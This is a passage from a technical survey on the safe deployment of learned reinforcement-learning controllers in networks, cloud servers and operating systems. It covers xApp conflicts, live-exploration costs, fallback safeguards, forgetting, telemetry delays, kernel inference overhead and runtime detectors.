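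### Conflicts between controllers in mobile networks

Controllers can also interfere with each other when they adjust different settings of the same system. Researchers have studied this mainly in Open RAN, a set of standards for the radio access network, the base stations and other equipment that connect phones. Open RAN lets an operator install control programs, called xApps, from different vendors. These programs adjust the network every 10 milliseconds to 1 second.

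Cinemre, Mahmoodi and Farzaneh (2025), in *xApp Conflict Mitigation with Scheduler*, used reinforcement learning to train two xApps separately, one to set transmission power and the other to assign blocks of spectrum to users. In simulation, the network carried more data when a third learned controller chose which xApps to run than when both ran without coordination. A plausible reason is distribution shift, since each xApp changes the conditions under which the other learned to act. The same two xApps could work well together under other conditions.

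*PACIFISTA* (Brach del Prever, D'Oro and colleagues, 2024) tested two xApps with opposing goals on a network emulator. One gave a group of users plenty of spectrum, and the other gave the same users little in order to save energy. When both ran together, the allocation swung back and forth, and throughput was about 50 percent lower than with the first xApp alone. Both xApps drew their settings at random around fixed averages, so the experiment shows the effect of opposing goals rather than of learning. *PACIFISTA* also compared three xApps trained by reinforcement learning towards a shared goal and found little sign of conflict.

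Evidence from live networks is harder to get. *AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN* (2026) notes that most xApps are not open source, and that running several together does not guarantee a conflict.

One remedy is for xApps to share their intended actions. This increased throughput in the simulations reported in *Team Learning-Based Resource Allocation for Open Radio Access Network (O-RAN)* (2022), but the xApps have to train together, which is difficult if they come from competing vendors. *xApp Distillation* (2024) instead merges several trained xApps into a single controller, which an operator may need to rebuild when conditions change.

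*Experimental evaluation of xApp Conflict Mitigation Framework in O-RAN* (2025) tested a simple priority rule under more realistic conditions, on a physical testbed in Virginia. The rule resolved conflicts when two xApps tried to change the same setting. The test did not cover conflicts like the one between power and spectrum, where each xApp controls a different setting.

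## What goes wrong when a controller learns on a live system?

Engineers can avoid the simulation gap by training a controller on the live system it will manage. The autoscaler by Rossi and colleagues learns this way, as do SmartOverclock and related agents for Microsoft's Azure servers. But during live training, the controller's trial actions affect real users. Random variation in traffic also makes it hard to tell which actions were good, and training on the current load can erase what the policy learned from earlier loads.

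### The cost of trying things out

An untrained policy acts almost at random, and the usual bonus for randomness, called the entropy bonus, prolongs this. (Fugu avoids this cost because supervised learning can use chunks that any scheme has sent.)

Before building Mowgli, Agarwal and colleagues measured how much learning by trial and error degrades video calls. They trained a controller this way on a testbed and compared its calls with those of the heuristic GCC. During training, 62 percent of calls had a lower average bitrate than under GCC, and 43 percent had more freezing. The controller already had a safeguard that switched to a heuristic when it detected that the call was overusing the link, but this helped too little because it acted only after a call was in serious trouble. Calls also degrade again each time engineers train a new design.

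On some systems, the harm outlasts the bad action. A load balancer can limit delays by hedging, or sending a second copy of a request to another server if no answer arrives before a timeout. The copies add load, so if a learner hedges too much, queues grow, more requests exceed the timeout, and the extra copies lengthen the queues further.

### Handing control to a simple policy

*Towards Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in Computer Systems* (Mao, Schwarzkopf and colleagues, 2019) proposed a safeguard for this situation called training wheels. The learner chooses a server and a hedging timeout for each request. The designer supplies a safety condition, here that every queue holds fewer than 100 requests, and a simple fallback policy that takes over when the condition fails. This fallback sends each request to the shortest queue, without hedging, until all queues are empty. A fallback can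 be slow, but it must bring the system back to safety, and this one does so as long as the servers can together handle the load.

The takeovers complicate training. Early on, the fallback performs much better than the learner's near-random policy, so the quickest way to a better reward is to overfill a queue and trigger a takeover. Mao and colleagues therefore add a penalty, β, to the cost that training minimises:

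cost = sum over all steps of (time since last step) × (unfinished requests + β if the fallback is active)

The penalty weight β is set to 500, so a second under the fallback is penalized as much as a second with 500 more unfinished requests. Once the policy stops triggering the fallback, the penalty is zero and only the original objective remains.

The training algorithm learns only from the policy's own actions, so it discards data collected during takeovers. Repeated takeovers after a long stable period probably mean the workload has changed, so the program raises the entropy bonus to make the policy explore more, then slowly lowers it.

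Mao and colleagues prove that a prohibitive penalty leaves the best policy unchanged if that policy never enters an unsafe state. That condition is demanding because, in heavy traffic, even an excellent policy may sometimes let a queue reach 100. The penalty would then make a more cautious policy score higher.

They tested the method on ten simulated servers. Without the safeguard, response times began to grow without limit during the first 1 percent of the run. With it, the longest queue stayed below 300 requests through three sudden changes: a shift towards smaller requests, a doubling of the request rate and a reshuffling of the servers' speeds. Once the learner had adapted, its response times were 9.8 and 11.5 percent lower than the best heuristic's on the two workloads compared. But the heuristics with fixed timeouts used only the shortest or longest timeout available to the learner,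 so a heuristic with a well-tuned timeout might have performed as well as the learner.

The paper also says the learner never does worse than the fallback. That claim is too strong, because the learner keeps control until a queue reaches 100 requests, and until then it can serve users worse than the fallback would.

A takeover can also keep the learner out of the situations it most needs to practise. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Time-Varying Systems* (Hamadanian, Schwarzkopf and colleagues, 2022) describes this problem in video streaming. The learner chose bitrates only when the buffer was above a threshold, which started high and fell during training. Below it, the heuristic BBA took over, so at first the learner got no practice with a nearly empty buffer.

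One solution was to give the learner a false buffer level. Suppose the buffer holds 15 seconds of video, but the learner is given a level of 4 seconds, and the next chunk takes 6 seconds to arrive. The viewer sees no interruption, but the training algorithm can record a 2-second freeze. This works because simple arithmetic determines how the buffer level changes. In simulation, a learner without this protection initially froze the video for about as long as the video lasted. A learner given the false level avoided these freezes and eventually performed just as well.

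Mao and colleagues left open how to learn from the fallback's actions without biasing the training. *SafeExplorer* (2026) offers a correction for when a fixed recovery policy sometimes takes over. Its tests cover only simulated walking robots, where it reduced falls during training but did not eliminate them. With a sufficiently bad recovery policy, the robot fell about three times as often as in ordinary training without one.

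### Separating good actions from good luck

A safeguard limits the damage from a bad action but does not help the training algorithm recognise one. Pensieve, Decima and many other controllers learn by a policy gradient, which estimates how to change the network's weights to raise the expected return:

gradient = E[∇ log π(a | s) × (R − b(s))]

Here s is the observation, a is the action, and R is the return that followed. Changing the weights in the direction ∇ log π(a | s) makes action a more likely. The baseline b(s) is usually the expected return from s. The update makes the action more likely if R is above the baseline and less likely if R is below it.

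The baseline, b(s), is supposed to remove the part of the return that the action did not cause. It often fails to do this in systems tasks because the return depends heavily on the jobs or bandwidth that come afterwards. *Variance Reduction for Reinforcement Learning in Input-Driven Environments* (Mao, Bojja Venkatakrishnan and colleagues, 2018) replaced b(s) with an input-dependent baseline, b(s, z), where z is the sequence of outside inputs from that moment on. Each return is then compared only with other returns on the same input trace.

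In an invented example, a load balancer picks the shorter or longer of two queues with equal probability. The traffic that follows is light or heavy, also with equal probability.

| Traffic and action (invented example) | Return | Return minus ordinary baseline (−57) | Return minus same-trace baseline (−12 or −102) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light, shorter queue | −10 | +47 | +2 |
| Light, longer queue | −14 | +43 | −2 |
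| Heavy, shorter queue | −100 | −43 | +2 |
| Heavy, longer queue | −104 | −47 | −2 |

The shorter queue is better by 4 points in both kinds of traffic. But with the ordinary baseline, a run in light traffic strongly encourages whichever action the policy took, and a run in heavy traffic discourages it. Over many runs, the shorter queue still averages +2 and the longer one −2, so the policy would eventually learn the right choice. With the same-trace baseline, every run either encourages the shorter queue or discourages the longer one.

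The baseline does not bias the gradient, even though it uses future inputs that are unavailable to the policy. For any given s and z, the baseline is the same for every action, so its average contribution to the gradient is b(s, z) multiplied by the sum of π(a | s) ∇ log π(a | s) over all actions. That sum equals the gradient of the total probability, which is always 1, so the sum is zero.

The proof requires that the controller's actions do not affect the inputs. Job arrivals usually meet this condition, unless users resend requests when service is slow. Throughput recorded during video streaming may not meet it, because it depends partly on which chunks the player requested.

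In a simulation with two servers, the new baseline reduced the variance of the gradient by a factor of 50 and improved the reward on unseen traces by 33 percent. Across load balancing and video streaming, the improvement was 25 to 33 percent, enough to beat the best heuristic on both tasks. The same algorithm with an ordinary baseline had failed to do so.

Mao and colleagues learn the baseline by running the policy several times on the same trace and fitting a baseline for each half of the runs from the other half. This is easy in a simulator, but a live load balancer receives each hour's traffic only once. A program can record the inputs and use them later, but learning a baseline directly from long input sequences gave little improvement in early tests. How to learn a baseline efficiently without repeating inputs remained an open question.

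Recent work has extended the comparison but still depends on repeating conditions. *NetRL* (Peng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) starts from one network state, tries every possible action, follows several possible futures for up to four decisions, and scores each action against the group average. On video streaming, this raised the average score to 0.89, from 0.84 with a simpler group-based method. The result comes from a simulator, which can be returned to the same state as often as needed.

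### Forgetting yesterday's workload

Even a learner with a perfect training signal can suffer catastrophic forgetting when workloads change. A controller that learns on a live system keeps training without anyone deciding to retrain it, so a night of quiet traffic can overwrite what the policy learned about heavy daytime traffic. The policy also needs to explore when a new workload arrives, but each round of exploration harms service.

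Hamadanian and colleagues combine several remedies in one framework. A safety monitor and a default policy limit the damage, as in the training-wheels design. An environment detector classifies the current workload using measurements the designer chooses, such as how often jobs arrive and how large they are. Each class has its own policy, called an expert, which trains only while the detector reports that class. The expert explores for one period when its class first appears. When the class returns, the expert resumes with its old weights.

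The main test was straggler mitigation, or limiting the effect of the few jobs that take unusually long. The arrival rates and job sizes came from one day of production traffic at a web company in February 2018. The rest was simulated, with ten servers and a 10 percent chance that any job would take ten times as long as normal. Every 500 milliseconds, the learner chose a hedging timeout between 3 and 300 milliseconds, or no hedging. Its reward was the negative of the 95th percentile latency, and the safeguard disabled hedging when any queue passed 50 jobs.

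Whether a policy forgets earlier workloads depends on how fast conditions change relative to how fast it learns. The team first alternated three workloads on a fixed schedule. When each lasted about as long as a policy needs to learn it, a single policy forgot the earlier ones, even though its inputs included the arrival rate and job sizes. Those inputs barely varied while it trained on one workload, so it could not learn how to use them. When the workloads alternated a thousand times faster, the single policy trained on a mix of all three and matched the experts.

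Another common remedy is experience replay, which means continuing to train on stored past experience. Hamadanian and colleagues tried four ways of managing the store, and none worked well on every schedule:

- A small store soon lost the old workloads.
- A large one contained so little of a new workload that the policy learned it badly.
- Combining a small and a large store helped with new workloads but not with one that had been absent for a long time.
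- Separate stores for each workload remembered the absent one but did worse when a new one arrived.

### Why standard change detectors failed

Using separate experts requires detecting when the workload has changed. General-purpose change-point detectors are meant to do this without task-specific knowledge. The one in this study, MBCD, learns to predict how the system will respond to each action. When its predictions are wrong for long enough, it treats the environment as new and starts a new policy.

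With its default settings, MBCD launched hundreds of policies. The team tuned it to launch about as many as their own framework did, but it still did worse than a single policy trained by an ordinary policy-gradient method. On a 24-hour trace with slow, smooth changes, there were no clear boundaries between workloads. On a trace that jumped between quiet and busy periods, each period was shorter than the minimum the detector needs. Random variation in job sizes and delays also made its predictions unreliable on both traces.

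The framework did better than the single policy on both traces. On the 24-hour trace, its tail latency was 22 percent better on average and up to twice as good at some points. On the other trace, latencies were so much larger in busy periods that they dominated the single policy's training, and it performed poorly in quiet periods. The framework avoided this problem by using separate experts.

The comparison somewhat favours the framework because its detector was a statistical model fitted to the same trace used in the test. An operator could fit one only to past traffic. MBCD also used a different learning algorithm, so the detector may not explain the whole difference.

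### Remembering without separate experts

Some of the same researchers later removed the need to divide workloads into classes. Hamadanian, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2023), in *Online Reinforcement Learning in Non-Stationary Context-Driven Environments*, describe LCPO, which uses past data to stop the policy from changing its behaviour under old conditions. Each update solves

maximise return on recent data, subject to D(old policy, new policy) ≤ c on past data from different workloads

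D measures how far the two policies' action probabilities differ, and c is a small limit. Before each update, the program picks stored observations whose workload is far enough from the current one. It requires the updated policy to act on those observations much as it did just before the update, but does not reward it for the actions originally taken, which may have been poor. Measuring the distance between two workloads is easier than deciding where one ends and the next begins. On a smoothly varying signal, a slight increase in MBCD's sensitivity produced 34 change points.

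The team repeated the straggler test on two workloads from the same company. The table gives tail latency, with 95 percent confidence ranges.

| Method | Workload 1 | Workload 2 |
|---|---|---|
| LCPO, most conservative setting | 1,048 ± 7 | 586 ± 27 |
| A2C, an ordinary policy-gradient method | 1,716 ± 710 | 604 ± 109 |
| MBCD | 1,701 ± 112 | 678 ± 38 |
| Soft actor-critic, which uses replay | 1,854 ± 245 | 644 ± 27 |
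| Limiting changes to important weights | 2,711 ± 232 | 724 ± 22 |
| Best policy trained in advance on the whole trace | 984 | 509 |

LCPO had the lowest average latency of the methods that learned online on both workloads, but A2C's results varied so widely between runs that LCPO's lead over it is within the margin of error on both. LCPO also requires measurements that reveal the workload, so it doesn't protect against changes the controller cannot observe. Hamadanian and colleagues scored every method after a grace period for exploration, so the results leave out the harm done while learning.

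Newer evidence on replay is more favourable but not conclusive. *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* concludes that algorithms with replay are likely to suit changing environments better than those that learn only from fresh data, whereas Hamadanian's team had found the opposite in their systems tests. The newer study used driving tasks, and all three of its algorithms were sensitive to settings that engineers must choose before they know what future tasks will be.

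### Learning from logs instead

Offline learning has since reached a large production service, Microsoft Teams. In *Human-in-the-Loop Bandwidth Estimation*, Khairy, Mittag and colleagues (2025) trained the bandwidth estimator that Teams now uses. They considered live exploration too risky for a service with millions of daily users, so they collected about a million traces from calls that used the existing heuristic. The reward was a weighted sum of audio and video quality, predicted by models trained on human ratings. In a randomised trial on real calls, the new estimator reduced the share of calls that users rated poor by 11.41 percent compared with the heuristic.

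Offline learning avoids the harm that exploration causes, but chance still affects the logged rewards. The Teams estimator and Mowgli both learn a range of possible returns for each action instead of a single average, which makes training less sensitive to unlucky traces. *Selecting Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Stochastic Network Control* (2026) compared three approaches in a simulated mobile network with random fading and moving users. Conservative Q-Learning was the most robust. Like Mowgli, it penalises high estimates for actions that the logs do not support.

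A policy trained offline has fixed weights while it runs, so it does not forget its earlier training, but it cannot adapt until engineers retrain it. The new logs will mostly record the policy's own decisions, so they may contain few examples of the alternatives it would need to learn from.

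## What do bad measurements, delays and scarce computing time do?

A well-trained policy with the right reward can still harm a service if its measurements are wrong or its decisions arrive late. Both happen on cloud servers, where a controller shares the machine with customers' programs, which take priority. *SOL* (Wang, Berger and colleagues, 2022) reports 77 management programs, called agents, on Microsoft's Azure servers. Each has strict resource limits, such as 1 percent of the processor and 200 megabytes of memory, and a busy server can deprive it of computing time without warning.

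At the time, none of these agents learned on the server itself, though Wang and colleagues judged that 35 percent could benefit from doing so. Training elsewhere is often impractical because the data are too bulky and go out of date too quickly. Scanning the memory of one 16-gigabyte virtual machine every 300 milliseconds, for example, produces 100 megabytes of measurements a minute. But an agent that learns on the server adapts to whatever the customer is running, so engineers cannot test the resulting policy in advance. SOL is a framework for building such agents with safeguards against bad data, bad models and delays.

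### Two loops and an expiry date

SOL splits each agent into two loops that run separately. The model loop collects data and learns, which takes a lot of computing time, and the actuator loop changes the server's settings. If the model loop doesn't get enough computing time, the actuator loop can still act.

The model loop works as follows:

1. It reads a measurement, checks that the value is plausible, and discards it if not.
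2. When it has enough valid measurements, it updates the model and produces a prediction with an expiry time. In a reinforcement learning agent, the prediction is the action that the policy recommends. If the loop runs out of time first, it sends a default prediction from a simple fallback rule.
3. Every few rounds, it checks the model's accuracy. While the model fails this check, SOL sends default predictions in place of the model's own. Training continues, so the model can recover.

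The actuator loop acts as soon as a prediction arrives, or after a maximum wait. If it has no prediction, or only an expired one, it takes a safe action chosen by the designer. It also checks the agent's effect on customers or on the server, however accurate the model appears. If that check fails, the loop undoes the agent's changes and pauses until the problem is gone. Operators can also stop any agent and restore the server with a standard clean-up command, without knowing how the agent works.

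SmartOverclock is the only one of the three test agents with a conventional reinforcement learning policy. Once a second, it sets a virtual machine's processor cores to 1.5, 1.9 or 2.3 gigahertz, picking the speed at random 10 percent of the time. It discards any instruction count that is negative or higher than the processor could achieve. To check the policy, it compares the reward earned by overclocking with the reward expected at the normal speed, averaged over the last ten rounds. After five seconds without a fresh prediction, the actuator returns the cores to 1.5 gigahertz.

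The last check uses the share of processor cycles that do work:

α = (active cycles − stalled cycles) / total cycles

The actuator turns overclocking off when the 90th percentile of α over the past 100 seconds is low, which means the machine is mostly idle or waiting for data. This check probably doesn't protect against the known flaw in SmartOverclock's reward, because a program waiting in a tight loop keeps its cycles active and α high.

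### What the injected faults did

Wang and colleagues deliberately caused faults to test the agents. SmartHarvest lends a virtual machine's idle cores to other work and uses a classifier to predict how many cores the owner will need in the next 25 milliseconds. SmartMemory uses a bandit algorithm to decide which data can move to slower, cheaper memory. A bandit algorithm is a simple relative of reinforcement learning that learns which of several options gives the best results.

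| Agent | Fault or difficulty | Result without the safeguard | Result with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmartOverclock | 5% of instruction counts out of range | 17% lower performance | No loss |
| SmartOverclock | Broken policy that always picks the top speed, on a disk-bound workload | 268% more power | 18% more power |
| SmartOverclock | 30-second delay in the model loop, just as the workload goes idle | 36% more power | 3% more power |
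| SmartHarvest | Training on data from periods when every core was busy | Up to 40% higher 99th-percentile latency | Well under 10% higher |
| SmartHarvest | 1-second delay as the owner's demand rises | Up to 30% higher 99th-percentile latency | Increase up to three times smaller |
| SmartMemory | Workload that keeps starting and stopping | Target met 66% of the time | Target met 90% of the time |

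All these experiments ran on a single server. They show that the safeguards work against the chosen faults, but they don't measure how often such faults occur across Azure's fleet or how often a safeguard would interfere with an agent that was working correctly.

Performance can fall by 17 percent when only 5 percent of readings are bad, because one bad reading can distort a controller's choices for many steps. SmartOverclock uses Q-learning, which keeps an estimated return for each action and moves it towards each new result. In an invented example that ignores later rewards, the estimate is 10 for the wrong speed and 12 for the right one, and each new reward moves an estimate a tenth of the way. One false reward of 1,000 raises the estimate for the wrong speed to 109. The agent then favours that speed, and the estimate needs 38 correct readings to fall below 12 again. If 5 percent of readings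 are false, another false one arrives after about 20 readings, before the estimate has recovered.

The injected readings were deliberately out of range, so a range check was certain to catch them. A counter stuck at a plausible value would pass that check, and the agent's later checks would have to catch it.

The broken policy did little harm on a key-value store that always benefits from a faster processor. On the disk-bound workload, overclocking only wasted power. The 18 percent extra power still used with the safeguard probably came from the time needed to detect the fault and from random trials, which continue while the model is failing.

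SmartHarvest's measurements can mislead its agent even when the hardware works correctly. Suppose a customer's machine has eight cores, and the agent has lent out four of them. If the customer's programs keep the other four fully busy, the log records a demand of four cores, although the programs might have used seven. An agent that learns from this record will predict a demand of four and keep lending out the rest. SmartHarvest therefore discards data from any period when the customer used every available core, because the recorded demand is then only a lower bound. This loses information about the busiest periods.

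SmartMemory's test shows why an agent needs more than a final check on its effects. The agent had to keep at least 80 percent of memory accesses in fast memory while the workload repeatedly changed the access pattern by running for 150 seconds and then sleeping for 80. With only the actuator's check, the agent recovered quickly from brief violations by moving the most heavily used data back to fast memory. But when the model was inaccurate for several rounds in a row, recovery took minutes because the actuator was repairing damage that the model kept causing. Adding a check on the model prevented that violation. For this check, SmartMemory scans a random 10 percent of memory regions at the highest rate and compares the result with its normal, sparser scans. If the normal scans miss more than 25 percent of accesses, the agent switches to a cautious default that moves only the least-used 5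 percent of regions to slow memory.

### When late measurements hide the cause

SOL's checks can reject a prediction that is too old, but they do not help an agent learn from feedback that always comes late. Autoscalers constantly face this problem. According to *ScaleBench* (2026), research autoscalers for Kubernetes commonly run as separate programs that collect measurements at intervals and send their decisions back through the Kubernetes interface. New copies of the service then have to start before they can take load.

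In a hypothetical example, demand has just risen, and a service with six copies now needs ten. The autoscaler checks the load every 30 seconds and orders two more copies if the service is overloaded. A new copy takes 90 seconds to start.

| Time (invented example) | Copies running | Measurement | Order | Running and on order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 6 | Overloaded | 2 more | 8 |
| 30 s | 6 | Overloaded | 2 more | 10 |
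| 60 s | 6 | Overloaded | 2 more | 12 |
| 90 s | 8 | Overloaded | 2 more | 14 |
| 120 s | 10 | Normal | None | 14 |

The service ends up with four copies too many. The delay also makes it harder to learn from the log, where the overload ends right after the fourth order, even though the second order ended it and the fourth was unnecessary. The measurements at 0, 30 and 60 seconds are identical, but the controller should order more copies at 0 and 30 seconds and none at 60. A policy that receives only the current measurement cannot distinguish the third time from the first two.

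A control problem is called a partially observable Markov decision process when the controller's observations do not reveal everything about the system's state that matters for its next action. Asadi, Ali and colleagues argue in *Challenges in Designing Robust RL-Based Autoscalers* (2025) that autoscaling is such a problem. At the Technical University of Munich, they ran two autoscalers trained with PPO on real and synthetic workloads, and found unstable policies and degraded performance. They blame changing workloads, late and unreliable measurements, and interference from the orchestrator, the software that places and restarts copies of services.

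Interference makes it even harder to tell which action caused what. Kubernetes restarts copies that crash, and it leaves a new copy waiting if no machine has room for it. Suppose the autoscaler requests a new copy just as another one crashes, and the crash makes response times worse. From the measurements alone, it could look as if adding a copy caused the slowdown.

Two autoscalers trained with the same algorithm are narrow evidence for a claim about the whole field. But bad telemetry is a common explanation for why learned controllers are not used in production, and Khilji and colleagues tested it directly by delaying the measurements sent to Decima and to the autoscaler by Rossi and colleagues.

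Hand-written autoscalers often deal with the delay by waiting a fixed time after each change. This prevents the pile-up of orders in the example, but slows the response to a second burst of demand and keeps idle copies running longer.

A learned policy can instead receive its own recent actions as part of the observation. Sivakumar, Delalleau and colleagues (2019), in *MVFST-RL*, did this for congestion control at Facebook. Their controller sends a summary of the connection to the policy every 100 milliseconds and keeps transmitting while it waits for an answer. During the wait, the previous action is still in force, so the next state depends on that action as well as on the new one. They therefore replaced the state s with a longer one:

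ŝₜ = (sₜ, aₜ₋₁, …, aₜ₋ₕ)

Here sₜ is the current summary of the connection, and the other terms are the last h actions. In the autoscaler example, at 60 seconds the last two orders would be enough to show that four copies were already on the way, but not that Kubernetes had failed to place one of them. A history of actions therefore compensates for a delay better than for interference.

Sivakumar and colleagues found that a longer history helped learning. They also gave the neural network a memory that carries information from one decision to the next, and performance dropped significantly when they removed it. The finished controller traded some throughput for lower delay on the networks it had trained on, and did badly on an unfamiliar network with a much smaller buffer.

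### The cost of consulting a neural network

The simplest way to avoid acting on old information is to stop sending until the policy answers. Sivakumar and colleagues measured how much this reduces the data sent on an emulated path from California to Mexico. Over a minute, a sender that paused for 25 milliseconds at each decision transmitted 1.1 percent less data than one that kept sending, and a 50-millisecond pause reduced the total by 11.4 percent. Their policy took only about 3 milliseconds to answer, but a busy server or running the neural network on a separate machine could add to that delay.

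Even a fast decision uses processor time. Congestion control normally runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, while machine-learning software runs outside it, in userspace. Each query to the policy makes the processor switch from the kernel to userspace and back. In *LiteFlow*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2022) measured the effect with Aurora on four-core servers with a round-trip time of 10 milliseconds.

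With a single flow on a congested 1-gigabit link, Aurora achieved higher throughput when it made decisions more often. It delivered 672 megabits per second when the kernel queried it every millisecond, and 585 when queried every 100 milliseconds. The link's buffer held 150 kilobytes, which a flow sending 100 megabits per second too fast would fill in 12 milliseconds. With 100 milliseconds between decisions, the buffer would overflow for most of the interval.

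With ten flows and no congestion, the frequent decisions limited throughput. Aurora, making one decision per millisecond, reached a combined 5.5 gigabits per second, compared with 16.1 for BBR, which runs entirely in the kernel. Under Aurora, the processor spent 72.3 percent of its time handling software interrupts, mostly because of the switching. That share fell to 20.6 percent when Aurora made one decision every 100 milliseconds, and it was 12.6 percent under BBR. A server limited by its internet connection instead of its processor would lose much less throughput.

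To save computing time, engineers usually run the learned controller less often and let a rule that needs little computation handle the time in between, as Orca does with Cubic. Zhang and colleagues say that this reduces the problem without solving it. It also gives the rule more influence over the result. Acting less often works better for slower tasks. SmartOverclock loses little by deciding once a second, because many workloads stay busy or idle for much longer than that.

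### Moving the policy into the kernel

LiteFlow avoids switching between the kernel and user space by putting a frozen copy of the policy in the kernel and leaving the training in user space. Training stays out of the kernel because throughput fell by up to 90 percent when Zhang and colleagues tried it there with Aurora.

Kernel code normally avoids fractional numbers, so LiteFlow converts the neural network to use whole numbers. If a policy's output is a fraction of the link's speed, simple rounding would let it send only at full speed or not at all. LiteFlow therefore multiplies the output by a number such as 1,000 before rounding, which allows steps of a tenth of a percent. Across the networks tested, the conversion reduced accuracy by about 2 percent.

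In LiteFlow, the kernel sends the training program a batch of data every 100 milliseconds. LiteFlow loads each new copy of the policy alongside the old one, then switches to it in a few nanoseconds. Connections already in progress keep the old copy, so their sending rates do not jump.

With Aurora in the kernel, a single flow on the congested link delivered more than 800 megabits per second, and the combined throughput of several flows came within 5 percent of BBR's. Aurora still had to keep training, because with training switched off it lost more than 30 percent of its performance when the traffic pattern changed every 20 minutes. With training on, it adapted, but this took about 13 minutes.

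LiteFlow's rule for installing a new copy is weaker than SOL's checks. It waits until the training error has settled, then compares the outputs of the new and old policies on a batch of recent data. It installs the new policy only if the outputs differ by more than 5 percent of the output's range on every observation in the batch. This keeps updates rare, but if the policies nearly agree on even one observation, the old one stays in place, however much they differ on the rest. LiteFlow also never measures whether the new policy performs better, so an operator would need a separate guardrail against a bad update.

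Low overhead does not guarantee good control, either. Zhang and colleagues could not get Aurora to achieve high throughput on a fast network without the added delay. They measured the overhead there with a neural network of the same size that always sent at full speed.

Making a separate decision for every packet is harder still. LiteFlow took an average of 2.19 microseconds to run a tiny neural network that predicts flow size, while two versions outside the kernel took 4.34 and 8.09 microseconds. Full-size packets of 1,500 bytes arrive every 12 microseconds at 1 gigabit per second. At 100 gigabits per second, they arrive every 0.12 microseconds, so about 18 would arrive during one LiteFlow calculation.

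*LearnedCache* (2026) reports that even a perceptron, one of the simplest neural networks, adds noticeable overhead to each decision about which data Linux should remove from its file cache. It runs the perceptron through eBPF, a mechanism for loading small, checked programs into the kernel. *Machine Learning (ML) library in Linux kernel* (2026) describes a proposal to add matrix multiplication to eBPF so that larger networks run efficiently.

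Other teams have moved the calculation off the main processor. *Quark* (2025) runs a neural network inside a network switch in 42.66 microseconds, while the switch forwards traffic at almost its normal speed. *Toward Intelligent Networks via AI-Aware GPU-Native Packet Processing* (2026) keeps the packets and the neural network on a graphics processor. Under full load, the median time from a packet's arrival to a result was 19.5 microseconds, compared with 154.9 and 211.8 microseconds for designs in which the main processor schedules each step. Both systems classify traffic rather than control it, so they show only that the calculation can be fast enough for some network decisions.

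A network card with its own small processors may be enough for slower decisions. *Wave* (Humphries, Novaković and colleagues, 2024) moved thread scheduling, memory management and the handling of remote requests onto such a card, which needs 426 nanoseconds to write a scheduling decision and alert the main processor. Performance was 1.1 to 7.4 percent lower than with the same software on the main processor, but moving a memory manager based on machine learning freed 16 of the server's cores for customers.

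## How can a bad decision be stopped while the system is running?

Training cannot prepare a policy for every condition it will meet, so engineers also need a way to overrule it while it runs. SOL's checks do this for individual agents on Azure servers. Other teams have looked for safeguards that suit many kinds of controller. In most of these safeguards, a heuristic takes over from the policy, and the main difference is what triggers the switch.

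### Switching when conditions look unfamiliar

Rotman, Schapira and Tamar (2020), in *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, added a detector to Pensieve that hands control to a buffer-based heuristic much like Puffer's BBA. To measure how much Pensieve needed the detector, they first trained a policy on each of six sets of network traces and tested it in an emulator on all six. The sets were 3G recordings from Norway, 4G recordings from Belgium, and four synthetic sets in which every throughput value was an independent random draw.

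Pensieve beat the heuristic whenever the training and test traces came from the same set, but usually lost when they came from different sets. Together, the policies trained on the Belgian set and on one synthetic set beat the heuristic in only one of ten such tests. On the Norwegian traces, the Belgian policy did worse than a program that picked bitrates at random. Rotman's *Tackling Deployability Challenges in ML-Powered Networks* (2023) later used this example to argue for safeguards of this kind.

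Raw rewards vary too much between trace sets to compare, so the team rescaled them:

normalised score = (controller − random choice) / (heuristic − random choice)

A score of 1 matches the heuristic, and a score of 0 is no better than random choice.

The detector that needs the least computation checks whether the policy's input is unfamiliar. After each chunk, it computes the mean and standard deviation of the last ten throughputs. It then passes the latest five of these pairs (30 for the synthetic sets) to a one-class support vector machine, a classifier that learns a boundary around the training data and labels anything outside it as unfamiliar. After three unfamiliar labels in a row, the system switches to the heuristic.

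Another detector measures disagreement among policies. Rotman and colleagues trained five copies of Pensieve that differed only in the random starting weights of their neural networks. If the copies favour different bitrates, training probably did not settle what to do in that situation. The detector drops the two copies furthest from the average and adds up the distances of the rest:

disagreement = Σ KL(πᵢ, π̄)

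Here πᵢ is the probability distribution that copy i assigns to the bitrates, and π̄ is the average of these distributions over all the copies. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they become more different.

The last detector applies the same idea to value estimates. Five neural networks predict the return a single Pensieve policy can expect from the current situation. For example, estimates of 40, 41 and 42 differ from their average by a total of 2, while 10, 41 and 72 differ from theirs by a total of 62.

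For both kinds of disagreement, the heuristic takes over when the measure's variance over the last five chunks stays above a threshold for a set number of steps. Because the rule uses variance, a large but steady disagreement would not trigger it.

To compare the detectors fairly, the team set the thresholds so that all three performed equally well on familiar traces. With these thresholds, all three did better than the heuristic but worse than unprotected Pensieve, because false alarms reduced the benefit.

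| Detector | Training time | Time per decision | Scores on unfamiliar traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty of the input | Under 8 seconds | 0.5 ms | Highest average, and the least bad worst case |
| Disagreement among policies | About 8 hours per policy | 3 ms | Average below random choice, but a slightly higher median than the others |
| Disagreement among value estimates | About 4 hours per network | 4 ms | Highest best case, with a median close to the novelty detector's |

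Across the 30 mismatched pairs of trace sets, every detector improved on unprotected Pensieve's average, median and worst score. Rotman and colleagues suspect that policy disagreement did badly because separate training runs can find different good policies. The copies then disagree even on familiar traces, so the threshold has to be set so high that the detector misses unfamiliar ones. Value estimates avoid this problem because they all evaluate the same policy. They can also leave Pensieve in control on unfamiliar traces where it still works, whereas the novelty detector switches away from it on any unfamiliar trace.

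Only two of the 30 pairs have a real network on both sides, so there is little evidence about changes from one real network to another. The novelty detector measures only throughput, so it would not raise an alarm if a connection moved to a longer route with the same throughput. In 2023, Rotman still listed choosing the signal and setting thresholds as open challenges.

### Checking stated properties

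Unfamiliar conditions are only an indirect sign of bad decisions. *How I learned to stop worrying and love learned OS policies* (Saxena, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking the decisions and their effects as well. Its framework, Guardrails, is for learned policies inside an operating system. Each guardrail specifies a property that should hold and an action to take when it does not.

The proposal lists six kinds of property:

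- The inputs resemble the training data.
- Similar inputs lead to similar decisions.
- Decisions stay within legal bounds, such as the amount of memory available.
- Decisions are good enough. A policy that chooses what to remove from a cache should at least beat random removal.
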